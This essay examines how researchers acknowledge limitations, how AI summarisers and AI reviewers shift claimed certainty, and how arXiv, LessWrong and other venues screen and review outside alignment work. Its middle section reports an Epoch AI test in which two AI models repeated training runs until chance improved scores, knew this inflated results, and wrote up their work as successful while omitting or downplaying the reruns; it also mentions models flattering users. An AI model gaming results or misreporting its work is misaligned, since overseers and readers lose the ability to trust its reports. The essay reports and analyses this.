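John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of research, searched 400 articles published in 2005 in highly cited journals for the words "limitation", "caveat" and "caution". According to the Embassy of Good Science's *Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature*, only 17% of the articles used any of these words, 1% used "limitation" in the abstract, and none mentioned a limitation that affected the conclusions.

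The 17% is probably too low. Ter Riet and colleagues read each paper in a sample from 2007 instead of searching for words, and found at least one acknowledged limitation in 73%, with a median of three. The other 81 papers, more than a quarter, acknowledged none, and it is hard to believe that those studies had no limitations.

Peer review seems to improve how authors acknowledge limitations. ter Riet and colleagues cite an earlier study of manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which found that acknowledging limitations was the most problematic of 34 aspects of quality. It was among the aspects that improved most after review, but it remained one of the weaker ones. If a forum post gets comments, they may put similar pressure on its author.

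Authors are much more likely to write a limitations section when a venue requires it. Fewer than 10% of ACL and EMNLP papers had one while it was optional. EMNLP made the section compulsory in 2022, and 98% of that year's papers had one. By 2025 every EMNLP paper did.

The contents of the sections also changed, with the share that included a limit on scope, such as the languages or models tested, rising from about 30% in 2020 to more than 65% by 2025. Limitations concerning model size grew fastest. The number of different kinds of limitation per section rose from fewer than two to about three, although a typical section was only 140 to 150 words long. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn that the rule may not have caused these changes, since large language models arrived at about the same time and gave authors new limits to mention.

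Meanwhile, abstracts in machine learning have become less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026), which compares papers from before and after the arrival of language models, found that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" had become 23% less common in abstracts overall, and 31% less common at NeurIPS. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" were about as common as before. The researchers think this pattern fits AI writing tools removing expressions of doubt, though they didn't test that directly. Authors may now be putting their doubts in the section at the back, where fewer people read them, but this is only a guess because the two studies cover different conferences.

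Papers with company backing may also be less likely to state their limitations. Among the ACL and EMNLP papers, 57% of those written entirely at large companies stated a limit on scope, compared with 64% of those with no author from a large company. Large companies can afford to test more models, which could explain some of that gap. In the biomedical papers, ter Riet and colleagues found that industry-supported studies contained fewer acknowledged limitations and expressions of uncertainty, after allowing for differences in study type, size and journal. Neither comparison separates outside researchers from academics, and nobody seems to have counted the caveats in alignment forum posts.

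### Does honesty cost credibility?

Many authors expect frankness about limitations to count against them. Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012), in *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies*, thought that researchers probably balance "utter honesty" against the risk of not being published. *REAL ML* acknowledges the same fear in machine learning and repeats the NeurIPS author checklist's reply that a paper may fare worse if reviewers discover a limitation for themselves. That is plausible, but it is offered as reassurance and isn't a measured result.

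Experiments on the public give some support to being honest about limitations. Jakob Jensen (2008) found that people who read news stories about cancer research rated the scientists as more trustworthy when the stories included the research's limitations, especially when the scientists responsible for the study stated them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested ways of expressing uncertainty about facts such as unemployment figures, including in an experiment on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the true number might be higher or lower reduced it more. This is another reason to prefer "below about 3%" to "our results should be treated with caution".

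These results come from news readers and may not apply to reviewers, who are deciding whether to accept a paper or adopt a safety method. Reviewers look for weaknesses, and a list of limitations makes them easy to find.

More is known about AI reviewers, which human reviewers and conferences increasingly use. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had a language model rewrite 504 ICLR submissions in more confident and less confident wording, with instructions to leave the evidence and scope of every claim unchanged. Six other models then reviewed both versions, and all six scored the confident one higher more often, by a factor of between 1.3 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six, would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 3% only in the cautious one.

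The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging words per 1,000, compared with 1.5 in the originals. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. So an author who writes normally would gain little from these reviewers by sounding more certain, but could lose quite a lot by hedging heavily.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues varied hedging words, not scope caveats. They did not ask the models to compare "language models do not deceive" with "this model did not deceive in 100 prompts". The second sentence has no hedges, so it might escape the penalty for sounding unsure, but it might also score lower for being less important. An AI reviewer that scored the first sentence higher would reward authors for claiming more than they know.

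### How caveats disappear

Careful authors have little control over how others describe their work. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the health research they described. About 40% of the releases gave more direct advice than the research paper did, and a third made stronger causal claims. News stories were much more likely to contain exaggeration when the press release did. Much of the exaggeration therefore began at the universities, in press releases that the scientists often had a chance to correct.

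Researchers drop each other's caveats too. Steven Greenberg (2009) traced the citations behind the belief that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease damages the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Across 242 papers, he found that authors mostly cited the studies that supported the belief and neglected those that weakened it. Some also turned a hypothesis into an established fact without new evidence, by leaving out the word "hypothesis" when they cited it.

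Alignment posts rarely get a press release, but people do cite them, and many now read them through AI summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a claim:

- It can turn a finding about particular people into one about a whole category.
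- It can change the past tense to the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain".
- It can turn a description into a recommendation.

ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Conclusions in the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly in breadth from those in the original texts. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries with ones that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Asking the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled these odds.

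In one case, the original authors concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, taken weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, even though the original authors had followed good practice by putting these limits in the same sentence as the finding.

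Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often the models departed from the authors' wording. They did not judge whether the broader claims were true, and a change of tense is often harmless, so their figures don't show how often the models misled anyone.

The models in that study are now old. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested newer ones on a related problem, keeping the author's level of certainty when rewording a sentence. When asked to rewrite scientific findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of cases and made the claim more certain in 32%. Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse, changing it in 70% and raising it in 50%. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46%, but weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. By the same measure, human journalists had changed it in 24%, though under different conditions.

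Another language model judged which sentence sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average human rating better than a typical person's did. But people often disagreed about these comparisons, so many of the changes were probably slight.

There is no reliable fix yet. An instruction to preserve the original certainty left errors split about evenly between too strong and too weak, but about 40% of the rewritten sentences still changed. Advice also conflicts on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended lowering it because that reduced overgeneralisation in their tests, but Belem and colleagues found that the lowest temperature increased distortion. The findings may both be right, because Peters and Chin-Yee measured breadth while Belem and colleagues measured confidence.

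Where a caveat appears in a paper probably matters too. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study covered only one model and one publisher. But AI tools often can't get past a paywall and human readers often stop at the abstract, so both often miss a caveat that appears only in the discussion. The planned alignment journal's rule that authors display caveats prominently should help.

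Outside authors' posts and preprints are free to read in full, so a reader or an AI tool can check a summary against the original. Authors can also write the short summary that other people are most likely to copy, and include the model, the number of prompts and the bound in it. Some summarisers may still drop these details, but the omission will be easy to spot. Authors who use AI to draft their reports also need to check the drafts, which can overstate the results before anyone summarises them.

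### Do unknown authors pay more?

No study appears to have tested whether admitting limitations harms unknown authors more than known ones. In the closest experiment, Huber and colleagues put either a Nobel laureate's or an unknown author's name on the same finance paper. Every version had the same caveats, so the experiment can't show how much harm the caveats did.

Caveats could either hurt or help an unknown author more than a famous one. A reviewer who already doubts an unknown author might treat each limitation as confirmation, while the same words from a famous scientist would seem modest. But readers have little else to judge an unknown author by, so a precise and slightly embarrassing caveat gives them some evidence of care, which a famous author needs less.

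Someone could test this by giving reviewers the same paper in four versions, with a known or unknown author's name and with or without the main caveats, and checking whether the caveats lower the unknown author's scores more than the known author's. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many reviews as detecting a single effect of the same size. Only a small share of the people Huber and colleagues invited were in their main comparison, so this would be a large project with human reviewers. It would be cheap with AI reviewers, but people might react differently.

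## How can submissions be screened fairly?

Forums and preprint servers have to screen submissions quickly, and AI has recently made the quality of the writing a much less useful guide. Since late 2025 arXiv, LessWrong and SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, have all tightened their rules, and some of the new rules are harder on outsiders than on people at labs and universities.

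### Why good writing is weaker evidence than it was

A clear, well-organised paper used to be some evidence that its author understood the subject, because it took days to write and was hard to fake. Language models can now produce fluent text on almost any subject in minutes, whether or not the person asking for it understands the result. Many bad papers now look similar to the best ones at first glance.

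Screeners also have more papers to read. arXiv received over 30,000 submissions in March 2026, about twice the monthly number in 2020, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that submissions to one journal have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch and that their writing has become worse. Careless AI text is often still easy to spot, so the harder problem is a polished paper with wrong results, like the false report that took up hours of the curl security team's time.

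In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how such a paper can come about. Their organisation, Epoch AI, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new way of training language models, then compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much it slowed training.

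Both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. When they struggled to make progress, they had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their logs show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came from earlier work. These descriptions were not directly untrue, so a reader who looked only for false statements could have missed the problem.

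Reporting only the best of several runs can inflate a result a lot. Suppose a useless method's score varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true score, which could be mistaken for a real improvement.

Epoch AI tested one research problem, and developers have since released better models. But an honest person who lets an AI agent run and write up the experiments could submit a paper like this without knowing it. A lab employee could too, though a colleague is more likely to ask them how many runs there were.

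### Self-tests for AI-assisted breakthroughs

AI can also persuade authors that a bad idea is a good one. The LessWrong user eggsyntax wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025) for people in this position. Its warning signs include a long conversation in which the model praises the work, no previous peer-reviewed research in the area, and frequent use of words like "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent". eggsyntax believed many more people had been fooled than had made a real breakthrough, but gave no figures.

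The post proposes three steps:

1. Ask a different leading model to criticise the work, using a new account or with memory turned off. The author should not reveal whose work it is, because models tend to flatter, and should decide beforehand how much the answer will count.
2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publicly register what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
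3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, and publish it with links to the model's criticism, the registration and the data.

The first step takes only a few minutes, but nobody has measured its accuracy, which probably varies by model. eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Google's Gemini, which flattered people too readily even with the suggested prompt.

In the comments, Charlie Steiner objected to the second step as a definition of science. Scientists also make observations, build equipment and explain existing results, often without a new hypothesis or experiment. Rumbelow and Watkins's discovery of glitch tokens, some of the best-known outside work in alignment, would have failed this step because it was accidental. Steiner preferred to ask whether authors know the current state of the field and have worked hard to make the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax mostly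 agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would assume any exception applied to them.

Another commenter pointed out that a result can be correct and new without mattering to anyone. They also suggested asking a model to search for earlier work on an idea instead of asking whether the idea is new, because models answer "yes" to that question too often.

One reader of eggsyntax's post recognised their own project in it and felt "crushed and humiliated". The experts they wrote to never replied, and they didn't want to post their ideas publicly in case the ideas were good. They decided to write a paper for peer review, because reviewers would have to try in good faith to evaluate it. The reader thought the experts were probably swamped with nonsense, but warned that people with sensible ideas might give up.

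eggsyntax added later that an AI's involvement is not in itself a reason to dismiss an idea. As a rule for moderators, this is hard to follow when most of the AI-assisted submissions they see are bad.

### arXiv's new rules

Since late 2025, arXiv's computer science section has required surveys and position papers, which argue for a view, to pass peer review at a journal or conference first. arXiv, quoted by 404 Media, said the section was getting hundreds of surveys a month, that AI had made them quick to write, and that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". It described the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule. It had previously accepted some of these papers that were of academic interest and came from known researchers.

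Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has also required first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Before that, an email address at a recognised institution was enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly intended to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from "sending some rubbish". He attributed much of the recent rise in fraudulent submissions to AI.

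Endorsement on arXiv is a light check. Endorsers should know the author or see the paper, and they only have to judge whether the paper suits the subject area and whether the author knows the basic facts of the field. arXiv doesn't expect them to read it in detail or decide whether it is correct. One endorsement is enough, and most active researchers with a few years' worth of papers on arXiv can give one.

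In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they clearly haven't checked. He wrote that if they didn't check it, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). A ban requires incontrovertible evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, and authors can appeal.

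Dietterich said that after the ban, authors would need acceptance at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting on arXiv again. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv would ask for peer-reviewed work only in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and would typically lift the restriction after three such papers.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, welcomed the aim but doubted that arXiv could enforce the rule. He told Times Higher Education that a recent study had found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. Judging every case and appeal would take a lot of work. If arXiv punished only a few offenders, the others would have little reason to check their references.

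### LessWrong and SocArXiv

LessWrong's rules are mainly about who wrote the text. Its 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text. Established users could get help from AI, but were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that this had amounted to a ban on AI writing, which they enforced mostly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones.

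The latest version of LessWrong's LLM policy, from March 2026, appears in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors may use AI for research, code and light editing. If AI wrote or substantially rewrote a passage, they have to put it in a labelled block, even if they edited it afterwards. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on an AI-text detector, and this now applies to established users as well as new ones. The site has not relaxed its standard for new users and is unlikely to approve a first post that consists mostly of AI blocks.

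The moderators want posts to work as testimony. If a reader asks why an author is so confident about a claim, the author should not have to admit that an AI chose the words and that they aren't that confident. One commenter argued, more relevantly to screening, that writing something yourself is "proof-of-work" and that using AI greatly reduces the work.

Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, objected that he would have to label several of his widely read posts as AI output. He dictates a rough draft, has an AI tidy it in his own style, and edits the result. He suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and would not have triggered the detector. But they did not trust people in general to make this judgement, because even established users with high scores on the site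 often got it wrong. Authors can ask for an exception before publishing, though well-known authors are probably more likely to get one.

Until July 2026, the EA Forum relied on a rule that authors disclose AI writing. Some authors disclosed help that didn't matter, while some low-effort AI posts opened with a claim that the author had edited them substantially. The forum now labels posts according to a detector's score and lets readers decide whether to read them.

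In November 2025, SocArXiv stopped accepting most papers about AI models, including papers that tested them, for about three months. Philip Cohen, SocArXiv's director, explained that the pause eased the pressure on moderators and gave them time to write a policy. He said they also hoped the policy would guide independent researchers who want to meet scholarly standards.

Under the policy, dated 8 March 2026, authors may use AI for translation, copy-editing, literature searches and data analysis if they disclose it. They may not use AI-written text verbatim. The moderators are wary of grand theories with "fanciful equations" and of papers made up of many short sections and bullet points. They expect developers to train language models on these rules, and the models may then help people write papers that technically comply.

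SocArXiv also requires an ORCID, a free identifier for researchers, under the name on the paper. It does not allow pseudonyms, so nostalgebraist and mxdys could not post there under those names. SocArXiv welcomes work from independent scholars, but says they send a disproportionate share of its spam and AI-generated submissions.

### Who bears the cost

arXiv's January change did not alter the formal requirements for outsiders, who already needed an endorser because they had no institutional email address. Newcomers at universities now usually need an endorser too. In mathematics, institutional authors still have an advantage. According to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv may automatically endorse people who have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, but only if they have an institutional email address, so an independent researcher with the same earlier paper still has to find an endorser.

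The change may still have made things harder for outsiders. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor, and a MATS fellow can probably ask a mentor, but someone working alone may have to write to strangers, who now get requests from more people. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist, receives many requests and says generative AI has increased the number. At least one astronomer refuses every request because there isn't time to sort through them. mindcrime, a Hacker News commenter, supported arXiv's reasons but found it "very distressing" to think how much harder a first submission would become for independent researchers.

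An independent researcher had also complained to arXiv before the change, and *Open Letter* (2026) contains their exchange from 11 to 16 January. The researcher argued that the endorsement requirement disadvantages some groups, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. They also suggested letting authors without an endorser submit provisionally while arXiv reviewed the paper internally. arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions and had no list of endorsers beyond the information on its site. By the researcher's account, it never responded to the suggestion.

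arXiv's general defence is that endorsement costs much less than conventional peer review and helps keep the service free. It also points out that people without an endorser can post on their own websites or submit to journals. That is true, but in AI a paper on arXiv has become a mark of status, as Richardson told Times Higher Education, and a paper on a personal website has not.

Provisional submission would be fairer to people without contacts, but it would give arXiv's moderators more work. If, hypothetically, 1,000 authors a month each submitted one paper this way, spending ten minutes on each would take about 167 hours a month. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the growing number of papers held for review was already a "major strain" on staff and volunteers.

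The rule on surveys and position papers may affect outside alignment researchers more, because so much of their work is argument about systems nobody has built yet. It applies to lab employees too, and it should make it harder to favour known researchers. However, peer review takes months, and institutional authors may have another place to post their papers in the meantime. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, immediately gives Stanford authors a permanent identifier for the papers arXiv now turns away. Outsiders can use a forum or an open repository such as Zenodo, where the independent researcher posted the *Open Letter*.

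The one-year ban is the fairest of arXiv's three changes, because an invented reference is equally easy to check no matter who wrote the paper. But outsiders may find it harder to return after the ban if returning requires three peer-reviewed papers.

### What a quick check saves

Some screening is unavoidable when most submissions are bad. Suppose 5 of 100 submissions are sound, and a full review takes two hours and is always correct. Reviewing everything takes 200 hours, or 40 hours per sound paper.

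Now suppose that someone first spends ten minutes on each submission, and that this quick check passes 90% of the sound papers and 20% of the others. On average, 4.5 sound papers and 19 unsound ones go on to full review. The cost per sound paper is

$$\frac{100 \times \tfrac{1}{6} + (4.5 + 19) \times 2}{4.5} \approx \frac{16.7 + 47}{4.5} \approx 14 \text{ hours}$$

The check cuts the time required by almost two-thirds, but it also screens out one sound paper in ten. It depends on recognising bad work quickly. If AI polish helped half of the unsound papers pass the check instead of a fifth, the time required would rise to about 27 hours.

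The moderators could save more time by looking only at who the author is. Suppose 20 of the 100 submissions come from people at labs and universities, and 3 of the 5 sound papers are among them. These numbers are also invented, and are based on the assumption that a submission from a lab or university is six times as likely to be sound as one from elsewhere.

| Method | Total hours | Sound papers found | Hours per sound paper |
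|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 200 | 5 | 40 |
| Ten-minute check, then review | 64 | 4.5 | 14 |
| Review institutional authors only | 40 | 3 | 13 |

Screening by affiliation finds only three of the five sound papers and gives outsiders no chance, however good their work is. Overworked people understandably use it because it needs no reading and takes slightly less time per sound paper found. With the ten-minute check, a sound paper has a 90% chance of passing whoever wrote it, provided the checker isn't influenced by the name. This takes 24 more hours overall than screening by affiliation and finds 50% more sound papers.

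Measuring how many sound papers a real check wrongly rejects is hard. In this example, the check rejects about 76 papers, of which only 0.5 on average are sound, so someone who fully reviewed ten of the rejected papers would find a sound one only about one time in fifteen. A better test would be to add some papers already known to be sound, without telling the screeners, and count how many they reject.

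LessWrong publishes its rejected posts with the reasons, which allows another kind of test. An outside reader could look through several hundred of them for good work, which isn't possible when rejections are private.

### Judging the work instead of the author

A reviewer could spend ten minutes screening an alignment paper with checks that apply equally to a stranger and a famous lab. They could look up a few references, find the main claim and its evidence, and try one example, such as a prompt that is supposed to get past a safeguard. For a theoretical paper, they could look for one small case that the author has worked through completely. An author who can't provide any of these probably hasn't finished the work.

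This check would catch invented references and many of the grand theories that worry SocArXiv, but it would miss problems such as the inflated scores in Epoch AI's test. The models in that test ran real experiments, so their code could have worked and their references could have existed. To catch inflated scores, someone has to ask how many runs there were or repeat the experiment, which takes longer than ten minutes.

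A check like this could also reject a good theoretical argument that has no simple example. It would help to let authors appeal by pointing to the exact passage the moderator missed, as SocArXiv and arXiv both allow appeals. The process should be short, because a long one would use up the time the quick check saved.

Monperrus combines both kinds of screening when people ask him for an arXiv endorsement. He requires a verified LinkedIn profile and a complete draft, which he skims and then puts through an automated AI review. The skim and the AI review concern the paper, and an outsider can pass them as easily as a professor. The LinkedIn requirement excludes people who publish under a pseudonym, but not people without an employer.

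Checking identity is useful even without checking affiliation, because a one-year ban means little to someone who can come back the next day under a new name. But an established pseudonym such as nostalgebraist's could serve the same purpose, since its owner has a reputation to lose.

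## Which kinds of expert review suit outside work?

A paper that passes a ten-minute check still needs an expert to read it for several hours, and an author with no colleagues may not know one. Such an author can post on a forum and hope for careful comments, submit to a conference, or try one of the newer venues that pay their reviewers. AI models can review papers too. They cost very little and are fairly good at finding mistakes, but they seem worse at judging which research is worth doing.

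Theorists have gained the most from recent changes in expert review, because the new Alignment Journal is mainly for them. Outsiders who have run an experiment on one or two models still depend mostly on forums and conferences.

### Comments, votes and the annual review

Forum comments are the fastest form of review, often arriving within hours. They can also be good, like the ones that led nostalgebraist to correct the logit lens post. But some posts get none. Shimi (2021) asked in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* which Alignment Forum posts deserved a thorough review, and Charlie Steiner suggested one of his own because nobody had ever given him feedback on it. Votes take only a second, so they mostly measure interest.

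LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which members nominate older posts, review them and vote. The review of posts from 2021 ended in February 2023. This delay lets people judge what the work led to. In one self-review on the Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)* page, an author explains that a paper's negative results about interpretability led the team to abandon the subject a few months later.

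The annual review only covers posts that somebody remembers and nominates, so it does little for a sound post that nobody read. Reviewers are also scarce. Halfway through the second annual review, the *Review Voting Thread* counted 121 nominated posts but only 51 reviews, compared with 118 reviews in all of the previous year.

When LessWrong's organisers encouraged alignment researchers to use the annual review for their own field, one experienced researcher doubted that it would help. The researcher expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing, when comments on the details would be more useful. Typical commenters also didn't seem to know enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper. Another participant agreed that people on forums argue a lot about whether work is important but don't check it much, whereas academic reviewers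 are supposed to do both.

The same researcher argued that reviewers would have to be better thinkers than the authors, and thought this unlikely. Someone replied that reviewers only need to make different mistakes. Suppose an author and a reviewer would each notice 70% of the errors in a draft. If they miss errors independently, 9% of the errors survive (0.3 × 0.3). If they have the same blind spots, 30% survive. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an author may gain more from a competent stranger than from an equally competent friend who thinks the same way. The researcher accepted the logic but still didn't expect forum reviewers to catch much.

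Experts do check details, but often in private drafts by people they know. The researcher guessed that a public review would take ten times as much work, because it has to make sense to readers with very different backgrounds. Well-connected authors can therefore get a careful review that readers never see, while unknown authors may get no review at all.

### Early attempts at formal review

Alignment researchers had discussed starting a journal for years. Under one proposal on the Alignment Forum, the editors would be one person from each large lab and a few independent researchers. The journal would publish signed reviews with the papers, and at least one reviewer of each paper would come from a different part of the field.

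Commenters were mostly unenthusiastic. Some thought a new journal would have too little prestige to help anyone's career and might isolate the field further from mainstream AI. A physicist said the only useful thing a peer reviewer had ever done for them was find a typo in an equation. The journal also needed an administrator, and the person who proposed it didn't want the job. A more modest suggestion was to give people a token for each review they wrote, which they could spend on a review of their own work.

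In February 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret began a volunteer project to review Forum posts in depth. They hoped to learn enough to write guidelines for an official review process. John Wentworth liked the idea for his more finished work. He wanted authors to be able to invite readers to attack a post, and thought a post that survived should get more credit. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested reviewing the posts with the most votes, because errors there would mislead the most people. That makes sense for the field as a whole, but it doesn't help authors whose posts have few readers.

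The volunteers started with one of Kokotajlo's posts about a forecast by Ajeya Cotra. She had estimated how much computing power developers would need, using 2020 methods, to build AI that transforms society. Her median was about a trillion times what they were then using. Kokotajlo described five systems that people could build with that much. He argued that one of them would very probably be transformative, and that people who agreed should expect such AI sooner than Cotra did.

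Shimi's *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”* found the five systems worrying but criticised the post for assuming, without an argument, that a trillion times more computing power would be available soon. Kokotajlo replied that he had neither assumed nor believed this, and that his argument was about probabilities. If someone raises the chance that a trillion-fold increase would be enough from 50% to 80%, and scales up the chances for smaller increases in proportion, those chances are also multiplied by 1.6, so a 10% chance that a million-fold increase would be enough becomes 16%. Shimi admitted he had misread a key sentence but still thought that examples using a trillion-fold increase were little evidence about a million-fold one.

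Another participant then showed that scaling up the remaining probabilities in proportion can be wrong. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. They score 1 if the first is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second heads, and 3 if both are tails. The chances of these scores are 50%, 25% and 25%. Seeing that the second coin is heads rules out a score of 3. Scaling up the other two would give 67% and 33%, but the right answer is 50% each, because the second coin has no effect on the first. Whether Kokotajlo's scaling was right depended on whether the evidence about very large increases was also relevant to smaller ones.

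The discussion was more technical than critics of forum review would have predicted. But Kokotajlo could correct the misreading only after it was public. Almost two years later, an organiser of the annual review praised Shimi's review, and did not agree that its main criticism was unfair until after hearing from Kokotajlo. In a journal, the author would normally have answered the reviewers before anything was published.

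Perret wrote the second review, in June 2021, about Abram Demski's plan for teaching AI systems to follow norms when no source of feedback is fully reliable. Demski's main example was learning a language. Perret objected that language has no single standard of correct use, and thought a technical passage at the end belonged in a separate post. The project seems to have stopped after this review, without producing any guidelines. Thorough reviews take a lot of work, and the reviewers were unpaid.

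### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal grew out of ILIAD, a series of conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment. After the first conference, in 2024, the organisers took more than eight months to publish nine papers. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), they had asked each submitting author to review two other papers, chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the next conference, ODYSSEY, held in August 2025, they tried paying reviewers.

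Philanthropic donors fund the Alignment Journal, which plans to charge authors nothing and accept papers from people with any affiliation or none. Its senior editors come from universities and nonprofits, and include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus, a research nonprofit. When the journal announced its editors, it was inviting only selected authors to submit and planned to open to everyone in October 2026. It is unclear whether it did so or has published a paper yet, so most of what follows describes plans.

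#### What reviewers earn

Before its launch, the Alignment Journal published a draft formula for paying reviewers, and expected to change it after seeing how people responded:

$$\text{pay in dollars} = m\,(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a$$

Here $p$ is the number of pages without appendices, and $m$ is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one. The reviewer has four weeks, and $w$ is the number of weeks left when the review arrives. If the reviewer also writes the paper's public summary, $a$ is 1; otherwise it is 0.

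For a 20-page paper, a reviewer earns $500 + $100 = $600 for an ordinary review delivered a week early. A reviewer who delivers an excellent review two weeks early and also writes the summary earns $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. One $1,500 review and two $600 reviews would cost $2,700, close to the average of $3,000 per paper that the journal considers reasonable.

The journal estimates that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so a $3,000 review would add 1.5 to 6%. The proportion is higher for much outside work. Two months of an independent researcher's time costs $15,000 at the $90,000 a year that Wentworth reported, so the same review would add 20%. That still seems reasonable for work that might influence how companies test their models, but not for every forum post.

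The formula could lead an editor short of money to prefer short papers. The journal defends counting pages on the grounds that long papers take reviewers more time. Leaving appendices out of the count seems harder to defend, because authors often put their proofs there, and the journal may adjust the count in such cases. Editors would also help decide which reviews are excellent, and could favour their friends. Some people, including most government employees and many foreign students, can't take the money, so the journal plans to let them direct it to a charity.

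Paying reviewers could help outside researchers who want to review. University and lab employees can usually review during paid hours, but someone living on a grant loses working time.

The ODYSSEY trial used simpler rates: $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for the public summary. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at about $300 each, the cost was

$$2.5 \times 300 + 100 = \$850 \text{ per paper}$$

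The trial can't show whether paying people improves their reviews. When the organisers described it, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the payments. Every reviewer was eligible, so there was no unpaid group for comparison. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to reply to authors, perhaps because the conference deadline had passed. If so, the journal might do better to tie some of the money to those replies.

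Expert time is probably a bigger constraint than money on doing this more widely. Reviewing 1,000 papers at ODYSSEY's rates would cost $850,000, a small part of what funders already spend on the field. But the 2,500 reviews this involves would occupy about 14 experts full-time for a year if each took ten hours.

#### Reviewer abstracts

Most journals publish nothing about a paper's review except that they accepted the paper. The Alignment Journal will ask one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a reviewer abstract, an assessment published beside the authors' own abstract. In its instructions, ODYSSEY suggested 150 to 500 words on the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. It asked reviewers to describe a weakness specifically instead of calling something weak, so that readers could judge for themselves.

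The ODYSSEY paper *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence* shows why this is useful. Its abstract includes the claim that "general capabilities emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale", which a hurried reader might take as a finding about real language models. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, explained that the paper is a mathematical model of how a system would best divide a fixed capacity between general and specialised skills. The model leaves out learning, training and the supply of data. Saurous also noted that it was still unclear whether the model described general intelligence well.

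Daniel Herrmann was similarly direct about a paper by Demski on decision theory. He warned that its theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic", but he recommended it to people interested in how to evaluate decision theories. A review like this is especially useful to an unknown author because it gives strangers a reason to read the paper as well as reasons for caution.

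Authors don't have to agree with the reviewer abstract, and they can withdraw their paper if they find the abstract unacceptable. Editors will first try to find a compromise, which might weaken some criticisms. The organisers had feared conflict over this at ODYSSEY but saw very little.

Papers that the journal rejects will get no reviewer abstract. The journal plans to announce each submission once it passes an initial check by the editors, so people will be able to tell when a paper went to review and never appeared. They won't know whether the reviewers found a serious error or just thought the paper was dull. That could hurt a first-time author more than someone with twenty other papers.

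#### Who can review

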